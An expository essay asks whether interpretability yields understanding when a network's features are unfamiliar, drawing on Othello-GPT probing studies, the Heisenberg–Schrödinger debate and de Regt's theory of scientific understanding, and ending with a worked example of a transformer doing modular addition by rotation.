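# Whether interpretability yields understanding when a model's features are unfamiliar to humans

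## Features, familiar concepts and what counts as understanding

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. No programmer writes the rules the trained network follows, and people can learn very little about those rules by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how these networks work. Researchers usually look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally and uses to produce its output. An image classifier may have features for fur or curved edges, and a language model may have one for the language a text is written in.

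Some features match familiar concepts, which people already had, and usually had a word for, before anyone studied the model. Others match no existing concept. An explanation that relies on these unfamiliar features can be accurate and still leave readers unsure whether they have understood anything. Whether they have depends partly on how unfamiliar the features really are and partly on what "understood" means. A small network for a board game helps with both questions, because the rules of the game determine the right answers.

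### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A square can change hands many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

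In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer (the type of network used in current language models), to predict a legal next move in Othello. Its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a sequence of squares. It never received a board, the rules or the colour of a disc. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory alone cannot explain this, because the network also did well on games unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

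The network might therefore be keeping track of the board, in which case its activations must encode the board's state. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. Othello-GPT computes a new list of 512 numbers at every layer after every move.

Li and colleagues searched these lists with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recover a chosen property from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, the simplest kind, uses fixed weights to compute a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest sum. At every layer, linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29% error of similar probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were tiny two-layer networks,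 reduced the error to 1.7%.

A good score is weaker evidence when the probe is powerful, because the probe may be doing some of the computation itself. Neel Nanda described the extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*: a probe strong enough to extract the list of moves from the activation could then work out the board by itself, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network with that work. One control is evidence against this here, since the nonlinear probes still failed on about 26% of squares when the network had random weights, but interventions gave stronger evidence.

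An intervention deliberately changes an activation to test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues took a position from a game, adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched a board with one disc altered, and let the network finish its computation. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position without the intervention to 0.12 with it. They repeated the test on boards that no legal game can reach, where learned associations between particular games and replies should be useless, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

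The researchers could find the network's representation of the board and change it, but the representation looked complicated, and they concluded that it was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour as Li and colleagues had. A black disc therefore counts as "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75% in the same tests.

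The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* is +1. Suppose the activation carries *m* and *t* as two separate quantities. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *k*, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways of being black (both +1, or both −1) give sums that add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. The two ways of being white also give sums that add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A two-layer probe can combine the two quantities and recover the colour, which is consistent with the high scores that Li and colleagues obtained with nonlinear probes.

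Editing the network's representation of the board became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues could turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's own just by adding a fixed list of numbers, the "mine" direction for that square, to the activation at each layer. Average errors dropped from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors on average. They also found components that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves, as one would expect if the network represents the board in terms of "mine" and "theirs" throughout.

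Later work has mostly strengthened the contrast. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared probes with a much cruder baseline, a classifier based only on which player had placed each disc, ignoring any later changes of colour. With the labels black, white and empty, the baseline scored 80% and the linear probe 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks captured discs. With mine, theirs and empty, the baseline scored 81% and the probe 99%. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that linear probes with the relative labels also work on networks trained on variants of the game with altered rules.

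In hindsight the relative code is the obvious one, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players: "a line of theirs that ends in one of mine". In terms of black and white, the rule needs two versions and a reminder of whose turn it is. Black and white seemed sensible to people looking at the board from outside, but the network predicts moves for each side in turn. Nanda and colleagues drew a general warning from the episode about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

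### Many local rules

There is good but incomplete evidence that the network first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues themselves reported some of the evidence against this account. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the correct board. Perhaps the network can take shortcuts when the board is nearly full, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. The board still matters at that stage, because interventions on late positions continued to work, leaving 0.11 errors, compared with about 2 without them. Most likely, several mechanisms run side by side.

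The network's method of computing the board is also less elegant than the board itself. A person replays the game one move at a time, flipping discs, for up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot run through 60 steps in order. An interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), describes signs that the network instead relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 is really "mine". The network then takes longer to settle on the correct state, and later layers make up for the error.

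Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. One reader replied to the report that a short program can look exactly like a collection of unrelated local rules if it is unrolled so that all its checks happen at once. This seems right, and it means that researchers would have to examine the rules together, rather than one at a time, to determine whether they have a short description.

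In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to write a short rule for every neuron (a single computing unit) in part of the network, using only the state of the squares and the latest move. In one layer, compact rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. In a demanding test of these rules, the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the rules themselves, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas deleting those neurons seriously impaired it. The method did not explain the rest of the layer. When Singh and colleagues disabled the neurons for one particular pattern, the network often still predicted the move that the pattern made legal, so other parts of the network must also contribute to that prediction.

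Another doubt is whether the networks rely on their board representation when they learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took several kinds of network trained on Othello and briefly trained them further on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that based its learning on the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position and distinguish them if they don't. The networks did this poorly, and tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. This does not contradict the probe results, since an activation can contain the whole board while new learning draws on only part of it. But the claim that the network has a model of the board is safer when applied to predicting legal moves than to every task the network might later be trained on.

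The training data matters as well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier results showing that a version trained on real championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. A network may also represent the board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the board in networks with a single layer, but only the deeper networks used it to make predictions. A probe cannot show whether a network uses a feature it represents, so a claim about a feature needs support from an intervention.

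### Vehicles, contents and dictionaries

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, and for the part of the network that responds to curves, and this double usage causes trouble. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, proposes resolving it with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is what it is about, and its vehicle is whatever carries that content. On a map, the territory is the content and the lines are the vehicle. In these terms, a feature such as "the player to move holds D4" is content, and its vehicle is a pattern of activity across 512 numbers.

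People can correctly identify what a model represents but be wrong about how it represents it. Li and colleagues were right that Othello-GPT represents the board. The difficulty was in matching labels to directions in the model's activations, since no single direction stood for "black at D4" but one did for "mine at D4". The two ways of labelling the board contain the same information if you know whose turn it is.

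The directions may not be the most basic description of the vehicle. Probing 64 squares for three possible states gives 192 separate directions, with no stated relation between them. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) derived these directions from a more orderly structure. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state, then represents the board as a sum of products, each pairing a square's vector with the vector for its current state. It recovers the board with 99% accuracy using little more than half as many parameters as the linear probes, and interventions based on it succeed as well. Both descriptions have the same content. In other networks, the way the content itself is naturally divided may surprise people. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*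 (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents the puzzle by the groups of cells that its rules constrain, whereas a person would probably have expected one feature per cell.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without being given concepts such as squares or discs. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, and training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation accurately with as few entries as possible. Researchers then inspect the inputs that switch each entry on and try to label what it represents, and these labels can be wrong. The method can therefore find features that have no name yet, but it does not guarantee that the entries are the network's own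 units. Cao and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the tools that recover Othello boards, yet one report they cite found only 9 of 180 board features in this way. Dictionary size also affects the result, since a larger dictionary may split one entry into several narrower ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that this is always a defect. They argue that a network may have no uniquely correct division into parts, just as biologists study an animal as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain.

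### Familiar, unfamiliar and alien

Features vary in how unfamiliar they are to humans. The concept "mine at D4" is familiar to anyone who has played a board game, and researchers had some trouble finding it only because they had started with a different concept.

The rule about A4 is less familiar. No Othello player has a word for "A4 was just played, with B4 and C4 occupied, whoever occupies them", or any reason to want one, because the condition seems incomplete to a person. But the rule can be explained in one sentence, and someone who has read the explanation can say when the rule will apply and when it will cause the network to make a mistake. It is an unfamiliar feature, one that matches no familiar concept but that people might learn to recognise and reason with. Most of the interesting cases in interpretability are features of this kind, and they differ greatly in how much training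 people need to learn them.

An alien concept, in the strict sense, would be one that a model relies on and that humans could not understand even with good explanations and aids. Nothing in the work on Othello-GPT is a candidate, and it is an open question whether any network has such concepts. The standard is hard to meet because people who have repeatedly failed to understand a concept might still succeed with better help.

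Othello-GPT is a good reason to keep that in mind. The linear probes in the first study failed only because the researchers had described the game in the wrong terms, but a pessimist could have concluded that the network represented the game in a way of its own that only another network could decode. Nanda and colleagues give an imaginary example of how much can depend on the description. Suppose a network that computes gravity contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The same neuron can be called an awkward, nonlinear representation of distance or, since gravitational force depends on the squared distance, a direct representation of the quantity that matters.

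### Three things people call understanding

Someone who says "now I understand how it works" may be reporting a feeling of insight. Such feelings motivate researchers, but they are poor evidence of understanding. For example, the account that Othello-GPT first works out the board and then finds the moves is very satisfying, but it is often wrong about the order of these steps for much of the second half of a game.

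The same words may instead refer to an ability to predict and intervene. Li and colleagues already had much of this ability. They could change one disc in the network's internal board and predict which moves it would then output, using only the rules of Othello and without working through the network's 25 million parameters. They could do this even though they were wrong about how the network encoded the discs. By their measure, the new labels reduced errors only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10 per position.

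People's grasp of the explanation did improve, meaning that they better understood what the parts do and why their arrangement produces the behaviour. The idea of "mine" and "theirs" explains several facts that had looked separate, including the failure of linear probes for black and white, the success of nonlinear ones, and the components that attend to every other move. Grasping an explanation is different from predicting correctly, but it should bring some ability to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone who claims to grasp an explanation but cannot say what the network will do in a new case probably only feels that they understand it.

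This leaves open what sort of concepts an explanation may use. The familiarity view holds that understanding something means reducing it to concepts one already has. The fluency view, which draws mainly on the philosopher Henk de Regt's theory of scientific understanding, holds that understanding can come from practised skill in using a theory, however unfamiliar its concepts. Othello-GPT can't be used to decide between these views, because even a rule like the one for A4 can be broken down into squares, discs and turns, which are already familiar.

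## Quantum mechanics: understanding a theory that cannot be pictured

In the 1920s, physicists developed quantum mechanics, which describes atoms and the particles inside them. The theory gave correct predictions, but it did not break down easily into familiar parts, and nobody could draw the things it described. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger each produced a version of it, and they disagreed about whether anyone could understand a theory without a picture.

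### Matrices and waves

Heisenberg's version, matrix mechanics, came first, in 1925. Earlier physicists had imagined electrons circling an atom's nucleus as planets circle the sun. Heisenberg dropped the orbits and kept only quantities that experimenters could measure, such as the frequency and intensity of the light that atoms give off. In matrix mechanics, physicists arrange such quantities in tables of numbers, called matrices, and the order of multiplication matters. If *p* is an electron's momentum (its mass times its velocity) and *q* is its position, then *pq* − *qp* equals −*iħ*, where *ħ* is a very small constant of nature and *i* is the square root of −1. For ordinary numbers, the result would be zero. Nothing in everyday experience helps people picture what this equation means for an electron.

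Matrix mechanics was also hard to use. De Haro and de Regt (2018) recount in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* that most physicists outside a small circle around Copenhagen ignored it. They could not solve general problems with it, and explaining the light from even hydrogen, the simplest atom, took an extremely complicated calculation.

Schrödinger's wave mechanics followed in 1926. It describes an electron by a wave function, a quantity spread out in space that changes smoothly over time. Physicists already knew how to work with wave equations, so the theory suited their skills much better. They could derive the hydrogen spectrum quite easily and solve problems they previously could not. Schrödinger thought wave mechanics was better in principle too. He argued that people cannot change their habit of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot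 understand at all". According to *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019), the Munich physicist Wilhelm Wien told Heisenberg that Schrödinger's work would soon replace his "atomic mysticism".

But the waves could not be the picture that Schrödinger wanted. For one electron, the wave function has a value at each point of ordinary space. For two electrons, it has a value for each pair of positions, which takes six coordinates to specify. For *n* electrons, the wave function is defined on a space of 3*n* dimensions, which is 18 for a single carbon atom, so nobody can picture it as a wave moving through ordinary space.

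Schrödinger argued in 1926 that the two versions were mathematically equivalent. Physicists were therefore choosing between two forms of one theory, one of which was far easier to use, much as one set of labels made the Othello board far easier to find than another.

### Heisenberg's new meaning for an old word

Heisenberg answered Schrödinger in 1927, in the paper that introduced the uncertainty principle. Its German title contains the word *anschaulich*, which Schrödinger had used to mean roughly "visualisable" but which can also mean "intuitive". Heisenberg begins with what it takes to "understand the physical content" of a theory in one English translation, *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics*, or to understand a theory "intuitively" in another, *The Actual Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics*. In both, he requires that people can see qualitatively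 what the theory implies for experiments in all simple cases, and that they have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions.

Understanding a theory does not require being able to picture it. Heisenberg's example was Einstein's idea that space might be finite but have no edge. Nobody can imagine looking at such a space from outside, but people can work out what would happen in it, for instance that a traveller who kept going straight could eventually arrive back at the start.

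He then reasoned about electrons in the same way. Suppose someone wants to find an electron by shining light on it and looking through a microscope. The position will be uncertain by about one wavelength of the light, so a precise measurement needs a short wavelength. But light arrives in packets, and a packet of wavelength *λ* has momentum *h*/*λ*, where *h* is Planck's constant (2π times *ħ*). When a packet bounces off the electron, it changes the electron's momentum by about that much, which leaves the momentum uncertain by about *h*/*λ*. A shorter wavelength therefore makes the position more certain and the momentum less certain, and the product of the two uncertainties stays at about *h*.

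The same reasoning rules out an orbit for the electron in a hydrogen atom. To trace the orbit, an experimenter would need light with a wavelength much shorter than the atom's width, which is about a hundred-millionth of a centimetre. A single packet of such light is enough to knock the electron out of the atom, so nobody could measure more than one point of the path. Heisenberg concluded that the word "path" has no meaning here. A reader can follow this argument without solving any of the theory's equations.

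*Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* describes this as a redefinition of *anschaulich*, and doubts that it convinced Heisenberg's critics. They could fairly complain that he changed the meaning of the word in dispute. But physicists wanted pictures largely to help them work out what will happen, and Heisenberg showed that they could do some of this without one. His argument still relied on familiar concepts, such as microscopes, collisions and wavelengths. It therefore showed that people can reason about an electron without a picture of the whole atom, not that they can do without familiar concepts.

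### What physicists got used to

Physicists and chemists later found new things to draw, such as orbitals, the regions where an electron is likely to be. Chemists now use the shapes of these orbitals to judge whether two molecules will react. The drawings are approximations derived from Schrödinger's wave functions, and they do not bring back the old picture of electrons circling the nucleus like planets.

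Feynman diagrams are a clearer case of something that became natural through practice. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, physicists calculate how likely a process is by adding up a long series of terms. *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* (Wüthrich, 2013) describes how Richard Feynman began using diagrams for difficult problems of this kind around 1948. Each diagram corresponds to a term, with lines for particles and junctions for their interactions. Two extra junctions typically make a term about a hundred times smaller, so a trained physicist can often see at a glance which terms matter.

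Feynman diagrams confused people at first. De Haro and de Regt stress that physicists had to learn to use them by practising with others who already could, and that within some years almost everyone in the field used them. On the standard view, a single diagram does not depict a physical event. Yet Weingarten (2025), in *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams*, observes that physicists now use the diagrams to discuss what particles do without referring to the calculations.

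This history partly supports both sides. Physicists plainly like drawings, and the diagrams succeeded partly because they are visual. But seeing a diagram was not enough to understand it, and the diagrams came to seem natural after training. De Haro and de Regt conclude that visualisation is a "contingently dominant" tool, one that scientists often prefer but can manage without.

### The familiarity view and Hempel's objection

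Schrödinger's demand for a picture in space and time was one version of an older idea. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin held that the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. The American physicist Percy Bridgman stated the more general familiarity view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that explaining a situation means reducing it to elements so familiar that we take them for granted and our curiosity rests. The English physicist Norman Campbell had argued in *Physics: The Elements* (1920) that a theory needs an analogy with laws people already know. His main example was the theory of gases, in which gas particles behave like tiny elastic balls.

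The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this view mistook a feeling of familiarity for an explanation, though the view is attractive because explanations have to stop somewhere, and something that already makes sense seems a good place to stop. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) traces the objection to a 1948 paper by Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. They argued that a feeling of "empathic familiarity" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific explanation. A story about angry gods explains thunder in familiar terms but is false, so familiarity is not sufficient. Nor is it necessary, because science often explains familiar things by unfamiliar ones. For example, everybody is used to the night sky being dark, but cosmologists explain the darkness by the finite age and the expansion of the universe, which are much stranger. If the universe were infinite,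 unchanging and evenly filled with stars, every line of sight would end at a star and the whole sky would be bright.

Most people may well first learn about the expansion of the universe by comparing it to something they know, such as a stretching sheet of rubber. A defender of familiarity could reply that people understand the expansion only through such comparisons. This is less plausible for cosmologists, since someone who had only the rubber sheet would draw many wrong conclusions.

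What counts as familiar also changes. Seventeenth-century physicists generally held that one body could intelligibly affect another only by touching it, so gravity acting across empty space seemed absurd. After Newton's theory succeeded, eighteenth-century physicists treated such action as a model of intelligibility. If the familiarity view allows for concepts that become familiar through use, it is hard to distinguish from the fluency view. The disagreement is therefore about whether concepts must be familiar beforehand. The history of gravity suggests that they need not be, as does Thomas Kuhn's point that people can learn a language they cannot translate into their own.

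Schrödinger might have answered that space and time are special because human minds are built to think in them. De Haro and de Regt reply that people once made the same claim about Euclidean geometry, and that physicists now work successfully with geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees. This is good evidence against one supposed limit on human thought, but it does not prove that there are none.

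### De Regt's two criteria

De Regt has argued for more than two decades that understanding is central to science, whereas Hempel concluded that understanding, in the everyday sense, was a matter for psychologists. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* (2001), de Regt based an account of intelligibility on Heisenberg's new meaning of *anschaulich*. *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) develops this account into what de Regt calls the contextual theory.

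This theory of understanding starts from the fact that only a person can understand a phenomenon, even though a theory can explain it whether or not anyone is paying attention. Quantum mechanics does not come with a ready-made description of real hydrogen atoms, so a physicist has to build a model of the atom, deciding what to leave out and which approximations are harmless. Physicists learn to make these decisions through training and practice because no set of rules covers them, and they can make them well only with a theory they know how to use.

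De Regt therefore defines intelligibility as the value scientists attach to the qualities of a theory, "in one or more of its representations", that make it easier to use. Simplicity and being easy to visualise are two such qualities. Intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as on the theory, because a quality that helps one group may be useless to another. For example, the Fourier account of how a small network does modular addition will be easier for an engineer who works with waves than for most people.

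Under the theory's Criterion for Understanding Phenomena, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence (empirical adequacy) and is internally consistent. Under its Criterion for the Intelligibility of Theories, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations".

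The second criterion uses "if" where the first uses "if and only if", so people who pass the test have an intelligible theory, but people who fail it may have one too. De Regt labels it CIT₁ to leave room for other tests. *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) reports a broader standard proposed by the philosopher of science Mieke Boon, under which a theory is intelligible to people who can reason with it to solve relevant problems. Someone who could solve problems in matrix mechanics only by long calculation might meet Boon's standard but not de Regt's.

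De Regt's own example comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases, as Kitajima (2025) recounts in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*. According to the theory, a gas consists of a huge number of particles that fly about freely, and its temperature depends on how fast they move. Heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container makes the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Somebody who can reason this way has recognised a characteristic consequence of the theory without calculating anything.

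The same reasoning applies to new cases. If the container shrinks while the temperature stays the same, the particles travel a shorter distance between walls, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure rises. The reasoning also helps people anticipate the exact result. Doubling the speed of every particle doubles both the number of hits per second and the force of each hit, so the pressure should be four times as high, and the full calculation confirms this.

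Campbell could have used this example too, because its particles are the same elastic balls. The example illustrates the criterion clearly, but it cannot show that fluency is enough without familiarity. Feynman diagrams are better evidence for that claim.

### Nine disciplines

De Regt developed the theory mostly from the history of physics. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, August 2026) examines how well it applies to nine disciplines, describing what researchers in each count as an explanation and which skills they use.

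The theory fits chemistry well. Chemists can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly only for the smallest molecules, so they reason about groups of atoms that behave similarly wherever they occur. They can often use the groups in a new molecule to predict how it will react. Astrophysicists have a problem closer to that of interpretability researchers. They write the physics of a star into a simulation themselves, but they may still not know which of their assumptions produced a given result. They understand the simulation when they can see how features of the model lead to features of the output.

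The criteria fit other disciplines less well. Neuroscience has many models but almost no fundamental theories, so a criterion about theories has little to apply to. Following a proposal by Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa, de Regt and colleagues suggest replacing "theory" with "representation" in both criteria so that they also cover models. In some parts of biology, such as natural history, exact calculations hardly matter, so being able to do without them is no achievement. Psychological theories often explain only how something could happen, which the existing criterion does not allow for.

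Skills differ even within a discipline. Some earth scientists use the physics of flowing water to study why one branch of a river fills up with sediment, while others study ancient deposits to learn how rivers changed course. The two processes turned out to be closely related, but each group still finds the other's work hard to follow without extra training.

The comparison makes the theory more widely usable, but it is not a severe test. De Regt and colleagues set out to highlight practices that the theory could account for, and they changed any criteria that did not fit. The more kinds of skill the theory admits, the less it rules out. The most informative finding may be that researchers in nearly every discipline value theories and models they can visualise, which slightly favours the other side.

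### Astrologers, feelings and correct answers

An obvious objection to de Regt's test of intelligibility is that a false theory can pass it. A skilled astrologer can see at once, without exact calculation, what a birth chart implies about someone's career, so astrology is intelligible to astrologers. De Regt can accept this, because understanding a phenomenon also requires an explanation that fits the evidence. Astrological explanations do not fit it, so astrologers understand their theory without understanding people's careers.

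This reply is only as good as the standard of evidence. A review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected that just-so stories, which people invent to fit facts they already know, might also count as intelligible, consistent and adequate. De Regt makes the problem worse by treating adequacy and consistency as values that scientists may weigh differently, rather than as strict requirements. The best remedy is to require successful predictions about new cases. Such predictions can be difficult to test in evolutionary biology, but they are easy to test in neural networks, because researchers can create as many new inputs and interventions as they like.

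A related worry is that de Regt does not require theories to be true. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) attributes to him the belief that a theory's truth is not what leads to understanding. This is reasonable for Newton's theory of gravity, which engineers use skillfully although it is not strictly correct. But it means people can pass the test and still be wrong about what is going on, as Li and colleagues were when they successfully edited Othello-GPT's board but misjudged how the network encoded it.

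The philosopher J. D. Trout raises a different objection, that the sense of understanding is unreliable and that understanding adds nothing to a good explanation. According to Kitajima, de Regt agrees that the sense of understanding is subjective and untrustworthy, but separates it from the understanding of theories and phenomena, which other people can check. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner report that Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm think the "aha" experience has some value as evidence, while Petri Ylikoski considers it harmful to research.

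Trout's worry still matters for how researchers run a test. People who already know the answer easily persuade themselves that they could have predicted it, so they should have to commit to a prediction before seeing it. Even then, they can predict correctly from flawed reasoning. Heisenberg's microscope argument led to the right relation, but Niels Bohr pointed out that it was flawed, and Heisenberg added a note to the paper admitting that he had overlooked essential points. The light does knock the electron, but the uncertainty also arises because a microscope has to collect light from a range of directions, so nobody can tell exactly which way the light bounced or exactly how the electron recoiled.

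Khalifa objects that skill may be unnecessary, because understanding is knowledge of a correct explanation. De Haro and de Regt answer that a student may know that the greenhouse effect causes global warming but have no idea how it works or what would follow if conditions changed. Khalifa could say that this student knows too little of the explanation. But as Kitajima notes, Khalifa has since accepted that "explanatory knowledge requires explanatory abilities", so the two sides disagree little in practice. Both would test the student's understanding with questions that the memorised answer does not cover.

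### What would count as passing for a neural network

Neural networks show why having a correct explanation cannot be enough for understanding. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that listing all of a network's weights and connections, together with the values in an image, explains why the network classified the image as it did. The classification follows logically from the list, and they hold that a complicated explanation is still an explanation. Páez rejects this in *Axe the X in XAI*, partly on the grounds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers. That is wrong for any network whose weights researchers have. Even so, a person with the list could only repeat the network's arithmetic, which de Regt's test does not count as understanding.

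Páez proposes that researchers stop trying to define explanation and ask whether people can use the explanations they are given. Drawing on de Regt and others, Páez argues that people understand a network when they can work out what it would do if things were different, and that researchers can measure this. The results so far are discouraging. In one study that Páez discusses, by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues, people saw maps of the parts of an image that had most affected a network's answer, but the maps helped them very little in predicting its answers to new images. In another, by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, people given rules as explanations got better at identifying the factor that had decided a system's advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations. By de Regt's standard, they had learned something about past cases but had not gained a theory they could use.

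To pass the test, researchers would state a theory of the network, or of one part of it, in terms of its features and how these combine. People would practise with the theory and then predict what the network will do with new inputs. They could use diagrams and rough estimates, but could not run the network or work through equivalent arithmetic. The predictions should concern behaviour characteristic of the theory, especially errors that nobody would otherwise expect, such as the positions in which the rule about A4 misleads Othello-GPT. The test would also need a comparison group with equal experience of the network but no theory, because people can learn to anticipate a system's behaviour without knowing how it works.

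De Regt's theory also leaves open what people are trying to understand, and this affects which predictions matter. Páez favours surrogate models, simple systems such as short lists of if-then rules that approximately reproduce a network's outputs. Someone can become fluent with such a list and predict the outputs well even if the network computes them in a completely different way. Predicting the outputs may be all a doctor needs to do with a system that estimates the risk of a stroke. To understand the network's own features, people also need to predict the results of interventions, because a surrogate that matches the outputs may fail when someone changes an activation inside the network.

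## A small network that adds by rotation

Addition suits this kind of test because everyone can check the answers, which leaves only the network's method to explain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one small transformer adds, using a method that schools don't teach.

### Clock arithmetic with 113 hours

The network learned addition modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 is 7.

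The transformer has one layer, with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but kept failing on the others. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

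A person would add 100 and 20 and then subtract 113. The network instead places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. It uses several circles, each with its own whole-number frequency *k*. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once. At frequency 14, each step is 14 times as long, so they go round 14 times. Each step is an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113, so the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, which the network stores as the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

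To add *a* and *b*, the network multiplies these coordinates together, following two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The results are the coordinates of the sum. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

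cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

For the right answer, the angle on the left is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can take. The right-hand side only multiplies the two coordinates of the sum by fixed numbers and adds the results, which the network's final weights can do. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

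### Five plus four, modulo seven

The method is easy to follow by hand with a smaller clock. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, so 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22. The second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43), or about 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2 on the circle.

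The scores for all seven candidates, at each of the three possible frequencies, are:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
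| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

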